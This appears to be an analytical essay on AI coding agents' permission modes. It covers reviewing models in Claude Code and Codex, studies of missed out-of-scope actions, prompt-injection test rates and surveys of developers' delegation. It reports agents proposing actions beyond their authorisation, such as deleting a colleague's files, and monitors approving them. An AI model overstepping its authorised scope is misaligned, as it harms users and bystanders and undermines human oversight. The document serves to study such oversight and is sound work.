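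Users had also picked their own modes, because auto mode was still optional on these plans. Anthropic advises people to personally review changes to important production systems. Anyone who followed that advice did their riskiest work in Manual mode, where a mistake was more likely to reach level 7. But people may use auto mode for longer jobs, which give an agent more chances to do harm. That would make auto mode look worse than it is.

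Allow rules may also explain some of the difference in harm between the two modes. Many users in Manual mode had broad rules, so some of the harm in their sessions may have come from actions that never produced a prompt. Auto mode suspends those rules, which is a real benefit but isn't evidence that a model judges commands better than a person does.

The flagged sessions are weaker evidence than the experiment, in which the person and the model judged the same commands. Still, if auto mode had been much more dangerous than manual approval in real work, the flagged sessions would probably have shown some sign of it.

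### When the request leaves the limits unstated

In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues reported much worse results in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They tested the reviewing models in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. Each task had an answer key listing what the agent was allowed to change, and any other change counted as out of scope.

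| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Yang and colleagues could not show statistically for any of the three that the model blocked out-of-scope actions more often than authorised ones. On these tasks, its approval was therefore very weak evidence that an action was authorised.

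An earlier test of Claude Code on the same tasks had gone no better. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) designed the tasks for *Measuring the Permission Gate* so that the user's aim was clear but its limits weren't. Claude Code let through 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because edits inside the project, which made up 37% of all actions that changed something, skip review. But even among the actions the model did review, it missed 70% of those that went too far and blocked 32% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues attributed the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the different workload.

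In one task, a user asks the agent to delete stale files from a range of experiments. According to the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't say so. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files as well, and the reviewing model approves. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so a reviewer could have enforced those rules only by guessing them.

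Anthropic's testers, by contrast, saw commands that were clearly dangerous as written. Anthropic's study therefore measures whether a model can recognise a dangerous command, while the other study measures whether it can tell what a user would have wanted when the user hasn't said.

To check this explanation, Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating the missing limits, such as which user's files the agent could delete, and submitted the same actions again. Claude Code's reviewer now missed 8% of the out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's 20%, and Codex's between 20% and 26% in two runs. These rates are much closer to Anthropic's 11% and 17%. False alarms fell to 2% or 3%. When the agents redid the whole tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

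A stronger reviewing model didn't solve the problem. With the original requests, a more capable OpenAI model missed 82 of Codex's 84 out-of-scope actions, while the usual one missed 77. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 missed one of 24, but only because it refused to answer whenever an action reached the second pass, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

Claude Code's 54% is imprecise because it is based on only 24 actions. When the researchers resubmitted those actions under the same conditions, its reviewer missed 10 one time and 16 another. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work, where many requests name their target. When a request did name its target, Claude Code and Codex proposed nothing out of scope. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, but a busy user's instructions often won't be.

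Yang and colleagues didn't test people on these tasks. A person at the prompt often has information that the model lacks, but it helps only if the person is paying attention. A developer who reads the prompt might see at once that the colleague's files are off limits, because they already know the missing rule. After 50 prompts, the same developer might approve the action without reading.

Sometimes neither a person nor a second model has enough information to judge an action. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project. In one project it removes a folder of temporary files, and in another it removes the source code and its history. Anyone who judges the command by its text has to treat the two cases alike. The browser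 game's author found a similar problem with a request to read a terminal's start-up file, which is much riskier for developers who keep passwords there.

Wu and colleagues propose running each command first in a sandboxed copy of the workspace. A reviewing model then gets a short report of what the command did, and the system keeps the result or restores the earlier state. On a benchmark of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% of cases with this method and in 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems, including Claude Code's auto mode. The new method and auto mode used the same model as reviewer, so the improvement probably came from giving the reviewer better information. The sandbox blocks outside connections because the system can't take back data once it has left the machine.

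### How Codex's Auto-review compares

In Codex's Auto-review, the model reviews only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, so the sandbox alone limits most actions. After the seven rejections in the illustration by Trębacz and colleagues, the agent took a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

Codex's reviewer also sees more than Claude Code's. According to OpenAI's documentation, it gets the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions, though not its hidden reasoning, and it can look things up without changing anything. This helps when a command identifies its target only by number. When Yang and colleagues tested nine models with the same procedure, adding such results cut the share of wrong job cancellations that the models missed from 60% to 4%, but only when the request also stated whose jobs the agent could cancel. A user may want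 a colleague's job cancelled, so knowing who owns the job isn't enough to tell whether cancelling it is wrong.

The extra information came with a more lenient policy, which sometimes lets an agent exceed its instructions when little seems to be at stake. The reviewer in OpenAI's Codex rates both how well the user authorised an action and how much harm it could do. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 76 out-of-scope actions low on authorisation. It blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the action was small or reversible.

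In OpenAI's own tests, Auto-review denied 90.3% of overreaching actions. Anthropic's March figures imply a rate of 83%, but OpenAI used artificial cases and Anthropic used real ones, so comparing the two rates doesn't show which product is better.

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test both products with 72 prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Each was tried ten times. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without any review, in bypass mode, only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and no review was 19.03%, so Auto-review prevented more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test is good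 evidence that those Claude models resisted these attacks, but it shows little about which reviewer is better. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, instead of switching to asking the user to approve each action. A user can overrule a denial for one exact action, but the retry is reviewed again, and the reviewing model can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

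### Who decides after the switch

In auto mode, the second model decides whether to approve each action, but Anthropic wrote the rules it follows. Those rules cover questions developers disagree about, such as how much harm justifies an interruption and how specific a request must be to count as permission.

The company can also change the rules later. In March, Anthropic listed pushing directly to main, a repository's primary branch, as blocked by default in auto mode. By November, its documentation listed pushes to any branch of the current repository, including the primary one, as allowed by default, although the model still checks what a push contains. A user who chose auto mode in March and kept it had therefore delegated more by November, even though a record of permission modes would show no change.

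Users can take back some decisions without leaving auto mode. An ask rule for pushes restores the prompt for that action, and administrators can tell the model which outside services their organisation trusts. Codex lets individual users rewrite part of the reviewer's policy. These settings require users to anticipate which decisions will matter, whereas Manual mode prompts them when a decision comes up.

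The mode also discourages clarifying questions, although according to Anthropic's documentation the agent still asks them if the user's instructions call for it. In the file-deletion task, asking whose files to delete would have let the user supply the missing rule before the agent proposed anything. With fewer questions and no routine prompts, the user has fewer chances to supply such rules, and the agent sets more of the task's limits itself.

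## What usage records and surveys say about users' preferences

Many Claude Code users switched out of Manual mode while it was still the default, and experienced users did so more often than new ones. This is the best evidence that permission settings follow users' preferences, and most of it comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of how much autonomy people give agents. In surveys, people often say they want to supervise agents more closely than they do.

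### How behaviour changes with experience

In the February study, full auto-approval rose gradually from about 20% of new users' sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. These figures come from people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anthropic took the gradual rise as a sign that trust builds steadily as users fit the product to their preferences.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. The study counted turns, each of which runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. At four turns per session, which Anthropic later found to be typical, new users would interrupt once every five sessions and experienced users about once every three.

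Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, people who leave Manual mode are choosing another form of oversight, which looks more like a preference than neglect.

Interruptions are only a rough measure of oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The change of mode would also account for some of the increase, since users who no longer see permission prompts have to interrupt to redirect the agent.

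### Other explanations for the rise

The study's curve groups sessions by the user's experience, but the people who reach 750 sessions aren't typical of those who start. Anyone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the study on 18 February must have averaged about five a day.

People who dislike approving actions may also be the ones who use the agent most. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If all 20 become heavy users but only 30 of the other 80 do, then 20 of the 50 heavy users auto-approve. The auto-approval rate is 20% among new users and 40% among heavy users, even though no one changed a setting.

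The tasks users give agents also change over time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classified about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to 20%. A user's 750th session may involve a newer model and a different kind of task than their first, so more auto-approval in later sessions may not reflect trust built up in earlier ones.

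The same figures also fit an explanation in which many users wanted full auto-approval from the start but took time to find the setting. For example, 45 of 100 new users might want it from their first day, while only 20 have turned it on. If a fifth of the remaining 25 find the setting in every further 100 sessions, about 40 users will have it on after 700 more, though nobody's preferences have changed. Growing trust would produce much the same curve. In this example, more than half of the users who want auto-approval are without it at the start because of the default, and about five still are at the end.

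Under all these explanations, many users could still choose their own setting eventually. The records are therefore evidence that a default doesn't fix behaviour permanently, but they don't show how long it delays users from changing the setting or how many it keeps from ever doing so. Even when users had reached 750 sessions, more than half of sessions involved some manual approval. Some of those users presumably liked Manual mode, others may never have thought about it, and others had probably written broad allow rules, which remove most prompts without counting as full auto-approval.

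Records from places where auto mode is the default are no easier to interpret. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic staff as saying that "almost every single person uses auto mode" at the company. But Anthropic makes auto mode the default for its employees, so near-universal use could reflect their preference, the default itself, or confidence in a product their colleagues built. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, so their sessions would mostly reflect the administrator's preference.

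### Long turns and the "deployment overhang"

In the February study, the growth in long unattended work came from a very small share of use. The median time Claude worked in a single turn barely changed from around 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

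Anthropic concluded that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning models could handle more autonomy than they exercised in practice. One reason was that the longest turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that existing models could already have worked for longer. Another was that, from August to December 2025, Claude's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

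The study also cites the evaluation group METR, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing this directly with its own 45-minute figure, because METR measures how long a person would need and Anthropic measures how long the agent runs.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, gives a reason to doubt the argument from smooth growth, because the longest turns temporarily got longer when a new model arrived. In its records from spring 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes with Opus 4.6. With Opus 4.7, it rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and then settled near 90. Jellyfish also looked at a few very long runs and found one of over three hours in which the agent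 was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish, so a long turn doesn't necessarily mean that a user has handed over a large task.

Even if the overhang is real, it doesn't explain why users held back. They may have preferred to keep tasks small enough to check, or a Manual default may have made long tasks too tiresome to attempt. Anthropic's study describes autonomy as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product", which is consistent with both explanations.

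### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's June report on expertise measured a part of control beyond approving actions: who makes the decisions about the work. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This was before auto mode became the default, so users were already leaving most execution decisions to Claude when they still had to approve most commands.

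People who knew more about the task got more work out of each instruction. A prompt in a typical novice session led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in an expert session. Since experts can better judge what an agent can do, this might suggest that informed users prefer to delegate more.

When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. That comes to about 40% more from the bottom of the scale to the top, compared with 140% without the controls. The expertise rating also depended partly on how precisely users framed their instructions. Precise instructions let an agent get further before it needs help, so the longer chains of actions may reflect better requests as much as a greater willingness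 to delegate. The report doesn't break down its results by permission mode, so it doesn't show which settings experts prefer.

### Differences between developers

If settings follow preferences, people doing similar work should choose different levels of autonomy. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Respondents rated how independently they let agents work in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Just over half gave a 4 or 5 for testing, compared with 34% for planning. But ratings differed widely within each activity. For example, 12% kept the agent under close supervision for testing, and 13% let it work independently for planning.

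The researchers attributed 27.6% of the variation in these ratings to differences between developers and only 2.1% to differences between activities. Neither a developer's general level nor an activity's average could explain the remaining 70.3%, which includes measurement error but also individual patterns, such as a developer who trusts agents with documentation and never with security. A developer's rating for one activity was only a modest guide to their rating for another, so the result doesn't mean that each developer has one fixed level of autonomy.

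Variation between people is also weak evidence about the effect of a default. If five developers had average ratings of 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 under a Manual default, and an auto default raised each average by half a point, all five would be delegating more, but the differences between them would be the same. A survey taken at one time can't detect a change that affects everyone equally.

Some of the variation may come from defaults. About 79% of respondents used Claude Code. While the survey was open, Anthropic changed Claude Code's default on some plans, but auto mode remained opt-in for large organisations. Developers with the same views could have given different answers because their sessions started in different modes.

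The variation implies that any single default will suit some people badly. It could also mean that few developers are close to indifferent, which would make the default effect small in the switching model. But respondents reported how much autonomy they grant, and someone can grant a lot without caring much either way.

Developers' choice of AI model in the same tools is better evidence of whether they keep default settings. Only 27% of respondents said they usually used the tool's default model, and 73% said they matched the model to the difficulty of the task. Developers evidently change defaults when they have a reason to. The choice of model affects the cost and quality of the work, and only 9% said that cost and usage limits made no difference to how they used agents. But the benefit of a stricter permission mode is much harder to notice, because it mostly consists of preventing accidents.

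The survey also shows why a setting can be a poor guide to how much control somebody exercises. About half the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these respondents, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, such as accessing the internet or running a destructive command. The share among everyone else was 67%, and the difference could be due to chance. People who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than people who didn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long they had used agents.

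Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable. They also didn't ask about allow rules, so they couldn't tell how many prompts each person saw. Still, someone who is careful about code isn't necessarily careful about commands, and a developer who stays in Manual mode may exercise much less control than one would expect from the mode.

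### What people say they want

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked Microsoft developers where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they didn't want it to handle. The 448 developers in the final sample described 1,535 tasks in their own words. Three language models sorted the answers by the highest level of autonomy the developer accepted in each one. Two researchers checked a sample and largely agreed with the models' classifications.

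In 74% of the answers, developers wanted at least to approve the AI's work before it took effect, and some wanted it only to make suggestions or not to be involved at all. In 10%, they accepted an optional veto, and in 16% they accepted full automation. The true share willing to give up required approval may be slightly higher, because when an answer could fit two levels of automation, the researchers recorded the lower one.

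Signing off on work is different from approving each action, so the 74% doesn't necessarily show support for Manual mode. A developer in auto mode can let the agent edit files and run tests, then read all the changes before merging them. That developer still gives the approval that most of these answers asked for, without being prompted during the work.

As in Anthropic's records, people with more AI experience accepted more autonomy. Years spent in software development made no detectable difference. Developers were also more willing to let AI decide on tasks they found demanding, and one said "there is simply too much work to do" to keep writing code themselves. That answer reflects the developer's workload as well as a preference for delegating, so it might change if the workload did.

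The general public gives similarly mixed answers. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of each of nine everyday tasks they would hand over if an AI could do it completely. Respondents wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. They were most willing to hand over travel and communication, and least willing to hand over emotional support.

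Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person stays partly involved or keeps the final say. One respondent wanted an agent to arrange appointments but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or similar control, while 66.2% wanted help or collaboration, which needn't include a right of approval. The 8.8% figure probably understates how many people want such control, because the question didn't prompt them to mention approval. Even so, there is less support for approval than the general conclusion suggests.

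These answers were about imagined agents. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use a real agent, the open-source OpenClaw, for five tasks with invented documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

| Task | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
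|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which version of an assignment to submit | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stands out because it reached another person and nobody could take it back. Choosing the wrong version of an assignment could have harmed a student more, but the agent only recommended a file, which the student could check before submitting. The experiment had only one email task and 20 students, so it can't show whether the permanence or the audience mattered.

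All 20 students named the missing confirmation as a risk, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One had told the agent to send the email but still expected to review it first. The researchers call this "delegation regret", in which a user accepts that the agent did the job competently but wishes it had asked first. The students gave their ratings after OpenClaw had sent the email without a preview, so the surprise may have raised the 4.65 rating. They might have asked for less control if the agent had shown them a draft.

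### Why wishes and settings differ

In a screening survey of 64 students for the same experiment, only 6% preferred full delegation. Yet heavy users of Claude Code let everything run without manual approval in over 40% of sessions. These groups are very different, but Wu and colleagues found a similar gap within a single survey of developers. In that survey, 63% said they required approval or warnings before risky actions and 64% often approved some type of action without close review, so many apparently want the agent to ask but don't examine its requests.

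One reason is that survey respondents can say they value control without having to answer 60 prompts in an afternoon. In terms of the earlier model of when users leave Manual mode, they report the value of control (*b*) but leave out the time the prompts take (*c* × *n*). Someone can therefore truthfully say they want to approve an agent's actions and still turn the prompts off when using one.

The available modes may also be a poor match for what users want. The students wanted a prompt before an email was sent and cared much less about one before a file search. A single mode for the whole session doesn't allow for this difference, though a user could approximate it by adding an ask rule to auto mode. Users who don't know about such rules have to choose between too many prompts and too few. Their choice shows which they disliked less, so someone who settles on bypass mode may still have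 wanted a prompt for one or two kinds of action.

Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy. Of the 175 who gave usable answers, 66% asked for more reliable agents, and 59% asked for firmer limits, a clearer view of what the agent was doing, or a way to undo its mistakes. One respondent wanted to decide what an agent could access or delete "without having to supervise every action". Developers who want such controls might delegate more if the product had a better sandbox, even if the default permissions stayed the same.

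Users also don't always act on the security concerns they express. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 software engineers about security and then watched them code with an AI assistant. None of those who did the coding tasks included a security requirement in their first instruction, even when they had just described the relevant danger in the interview. But some participants reported restricting their agents' permissions on their own initiative, so not everyone moves to looser settings with experience.

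A default could matter most for people like these, who have a view about supervision but don't reliably act on it. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that if teams don't set the boundaries of AI autonomy deliberately, they will "let tool defaults reset them with each release". Their survey can't show whether this happens, because they questioned each developer only once and didn't compare developers who had started with different defaults.

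## Trials and rollouts that can separate cause from preference

Separating the effect of a default from users' preferences requires comparing similar people who started with different settings. Researchers can create this comparison by assigning settings at random. A company can also create one unintentionally by changing its default for some users before others. In August 2026, Yan ran a randomised trial of permission designs, and ten days later Anthropic began its staged change of default.

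### A simulated day under three designs

Yan analysed results from 113 US residents who don't work in the software industry. They spent about 11 minutes supervising a simulated assistant as it sorted an inbox, got its user to the airport and tidied the plans for a trip. It proposed 18 actions. The user's requests called for 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach and included buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet and reading the user's bank transactions.

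| Design | Participants | Average number of prompts | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant approves each action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model reviews each action and passes on the doubtful ones | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The participant writes rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

In Yan's second design, a model had judged every action before the trial. It let eight through and sent ten to the participant, including all seven that were overreach. Participants therefore made the final decision on every overreaching action, whereas in Claude Code's auto mode a second model blocks suspicious actions itself.

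Participants in the third group first set a rule for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Each rule could be "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never". Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan found that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). The second difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let nearly all the necessary actions through.

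Not everyone in the full sample was assigned at random. The rules group was short of people after the first round, so Yan recruited more and put them all in that group. Among the 94 people from the first round, whom the program had assigned at random, the gaps were 25.0 and 19.0 points. The extra recruits therefore didn't create the result, although the first round had only 16 people in the rules group, so its estimates are imprecise.

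### Why the rules group approved more

Most of the overreach in the rules group happened because participants approved it when prompted. They approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group asked to approve each action and 46.1% in the group with automated review.

The two lower figures are comparable because everyone in those groups saw the same seven overreaching actions. The difference between them could easily be due to chance. People who saw 10 prompts showed no sign of examining them more carefully than people who saw 18, although 18 prompts are probably too few to cause much approval fatigue.

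The rules group's 66.8% approval rate is harder to compare with the others because its members saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask me first" for that type of action. Someone who had chosen "never" for private information blocked the request for bank transactions in advance, so they aren't counted in the approval rate. This excludes some of the people most likely to refuse, which would raise the rate even if writing rules had no effect on how anyone answers a prompt.

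This selection can explain only part of the gap. The rules settled 46 of the group's 245 overreaching actions without a prompt. Even if participants had seen and refused all 46, they would have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, and about half the gap with the first group would remain. Yan's trial can't show what caused the rest. For example, people may have relaxed because they had already set rules, or the later recruits may have been more willing to approve actions.

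Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 participants chose it for all four of their rules. Nothing was preselected, so most people actively chose to put off the decision. They did so even for private information, where only ten people chose "never", although it would have blocked two overreaching actions and no necessary ones. Participants couldn't know what the assistant would propose, so waiting to see may have seemed sensible.

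The trial also suggests why it is hard to find out what users would have chosen anyway. Before the simulated day, participants said how they wanted the assistant to handle eight example situations. In 56 cases, the assistant later asked someone in the rules group to approve a kind of overreach that the same person had said should never happen, and in 24 of those cases the person approved it. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the details, and others may have clicked without much thought. Either way, an estimate of their preferences would depend on whether a researcher used their earlier answers or their responses to the prompts.

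### From fixed designs to defaults

Yan's participants couldn't switch to another design, so the trial measures how people behave in each design but not how many would keep it if they could switch. In the earlier switching model, this is equivalent to an unlimited switching cost.

A trial of defaults would assign only the starting mode. A company could start one group of new users in Manual mode and another in auto mode, let everybody switch freely, and record which mode they were using after a week, a month and six months. It could ask a third group to choose a mode before their first session, as Allcott and colleagues did with search engines. The difference between the first two groups would be the default effect, and comparing them with the third would show which default was closer to what people picked when asked.

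Such a trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. A company that signs up thousands of users a week could recruit enough people quickly, though it would have to wait months to see whether the difference lasted.

### The steps of Anthropic's rollout

Anthropic didn't assign its new default at random, but it did introduce it in stages.

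| Date in 2026 | Change | Users affected |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Auto mode available as an optional preview | Team plan |
| 1–5 June | Auto mode available as an option | Customers of three outside cloud platforms |
| 10 July | Auto mode generally available, still optional | All Claude Code users |
| 14 August | Auto mode becomes the default for new sessions | Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 25 September | Auto mode becomes the default for interactive sessions | Users of outside providers, and users with telemetry (usage reporting) turned off |
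| 28 September | Auto mode becomes the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions | Every plan and provider |
| Late October | Planned as the default in most Claude apps | Pro, Max and Team plans |

Early users of auto mode had to take extra steps to turn it on. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported that an administrator had to approve the preview before a team could use it. According to Anthropic, developers using the terminal then had to run a command to enable the mode before switching to it. In June, Anthropic (2026) also required customers of Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry to set a variable first, but it dropped this requirement on 11 July. Data from these months describe people who wanted auto mode enough to set it up, in organisations that allowed it.

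Anthropic had expected to extend the new default to its Enterprise plan and the cloud platforms within about a month of its 7 August announcement, but this took until late September. The October date for the Claude apps comes from the company's 22 October update, in which it said the change would begin the following week.

The date the new default actually took effect also varied between users on the same plan. Anthropic's documentation gives the earliest version of the program with the new default, which is later for Windows than for Mac and Linux. Anyone running an older version still started in Manual mode.

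In November, unattended runs and organisations with the HIPAA configuration still started in Manual mode. On 29 September, Anthropic had made auto mode the starting mode for some unattended runs that used outside providers or had telemetry turned off, but it reversed that change on 16 October.

### Who moved and who had a choice

On 14 August, the new default took effect for people with no saved mode. People who had saved a different mode might be asked once whether to switch. Nothing changed if a Team administrator had fixed the starting mode for everyone.

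The people with no saved mode included both developers who liked Manual mode and developers who had never thought about permission modes. While Manual mode was the default, those who liked it had no reason to save it as a preference, so the two groups had the same settings and the new default switched both. The people who got a question had mostly saved some other mode, such as bypass or plan mode. Anthropic therefore asked many users who had already rejected Manual mode and switched many who were content with it.

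The week between the announcement and the change helps tell some of them apart. Anthropic explained in the announcement how to keep a different default, so anyone who saved Manual mode between 7 and 14 August probably did so on purpose. Those users are the clearest evidence of a preference for Manual mode, but they would be only a fraction of the people who preferred it, since most users don't read product announcements.

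The share of people who accepted the one-time offer would be hard to interpret because it would combine opposite changes. Users who switched from bypass to auto mode accepted more review than before, while those who switched from plan mode gave up a step of approval. Some early answers may also have been accidental. According to Anthropic's release notes, the company changed the offer on 28 August to wait until users had finished typing, so that pressing Enter to send a message couldn't also answer the question.

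Users whose administrators had fixed the mode don't reveal their own preferences, but they could still be useful for comparison. Developers whose companies had fixed Manual mode got the same new models and features as everyone else, but not the new default.

### Comparing users before and after

From 14 August to late September, new sessions started in auto mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans but in Manual mode for most Enterprise and API customers. Someone with the usage records could measure how much the use of auto mode grew in each group over that time, then subtract the second group's growth from the first group's. This difference-in-differences comparison would remove the influence of anything that affected both groups equally.

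The two accounts of why people delegate predict different results. The figures in this invented example are the shares of sessions in which people use auto mode.

| If the mode mainly depends on | Early group, July | Early group, September | Late group, July | Late group, September | Extra rise in the early group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The default | 20% | 70% | 20% | 22% | 48 points |
| Users' preferences | 60% | 63% | 55% | 58% | 0 points |

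In October, after the default had changed for the late group too, that group's share should jump by a similar amount if the default is the cause, and hardly move if preferences are.

The comparison has to use the mode people work in, not the mode their sessions start in. Before the change, a user with no saved mode always started in Manual mode, even if they pressed Shift+Tab every morning to switch to auto. After the change, the same user starts in auto. The share of sessions that start in auto would therefore rise sharply even if everyone worked in the same mode as before.

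The records would also need to cover several months, because the initial jump overstates the default's lasting effect if many people later return to Manual mode.

Comparing people who joined before and after a default changed is usually a good way to measure the default's effect. In the pension study by Madrian and Shea, automatic enrolment applied only to new employees, so earlier employees kept the old default. Anthropic's change also applied to existing users, so the same comparison would not isolate the default's effect. A developer who joined in July without saving a mode and one who joined in September both started in auto mode by October. If the July developer switches to Manual mode more often, the reason may be that they came to prefer it after a few weeks of approving commands. That would be evidence about how preferences form, and it could exist even if the default had little effect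 on which mode most people use.

HIPAA organisations could serve as a comparison group after September, because they never got the new default. They are probably more cautious than other customers, but comparing changes over time would cancel out a constant difference in caution. A bigger problem is the message their developers see in the terminal, which says auto mode isn't the default for their organisation and explains how to switch. The message might lead some people to try auto mode and others to think their employer disapproves of it.

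The unattended runs whose default changed twice come closest to the reversal test, in which a company undoes its change of default. After 16 October, anyone who wanted auto mode for those runs had to request it. If owners had only been following the default, few would do so. But in Manual mode, Claude Code blocks any action in those runs that needs approval unless the owner has arranged approval beforehand, so owners had a much stronger reason to act than a person at a keyboard would. The reversal would therefore probably show a smaller default effect than the one in interactive sessions.

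Companies that keep records of their own developers' sessions can't easily run these comparisons for August or September. Anthropic didn't add the permission mode to the approval events that Claude Code can export until 15 October, after the main changes. Anthropic must have earlier records of its own, since it reported how many sessions started in bypass mode.

### Other changes in the same weeks

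The subtraction works only if nothing else affects one group more than the other. Anthropic's release notes contain several changes that did.

Price is the most awkward complication. Reviews by the second model use extra tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and charge for use. Anthropic stopped charging for these reviews on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 7 August, a week before the default changed. The late group kept paying until 19 September, so part of any extra growth in the early group could come from the lower price. An analyst could look at the week from 7 to 13 August, when reviews were already free but Manual mode was still the default. Any jump in that week can't be due to the default, but it could come from the price or from the announcement, where users could read that auto mode had caught far more dangerous commands than people had.

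Anthropic also released new models close to the changes: Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, the day auto mode became the default on every plan. On 22 September, the company also changed the default model on the Pro plan and part of the Team plan from Sonnet to the more capable Opus. Users may let a better model work with less supervision whatever the permission default is, so a rise in the late group's use of auto mode in October could reflect the new permission default, the new models or both.

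Anthropic was also recommending auto mode to people who still used Manual mode. From 26 August, prompts for shell commands included an offer to switch. From 23 September, a report on a user's recent sessions included an estimate of how many prompts auto mode could have handled. The late group would have seen these suggestions more often because more of its members were still in Manual mode. If the suggestions led people to switch, they would have narrowed the gap between the groups and made the default's effect look smaller than it was.

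Measures of how much work people delegate would be even harder to interpret than measures of which permission mode they use. On 13 August, the day before the default changed, Anthropic made most helper agents in interactive sessions run in the background. On 17 August, it made Claude Code continue a session automatically when a subscriber's usage limit resets. Both changes could lengthen unattended work without changing who approves actions, and the second mainly affected the plans in the early group.

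Some of these influences make the default's effect look larger than it is, and others make it look smaller. Comparing the few days before and after 14 August would avoid many of them, but would reveal little about whether the effect lasts.

### Estimating what users prefer

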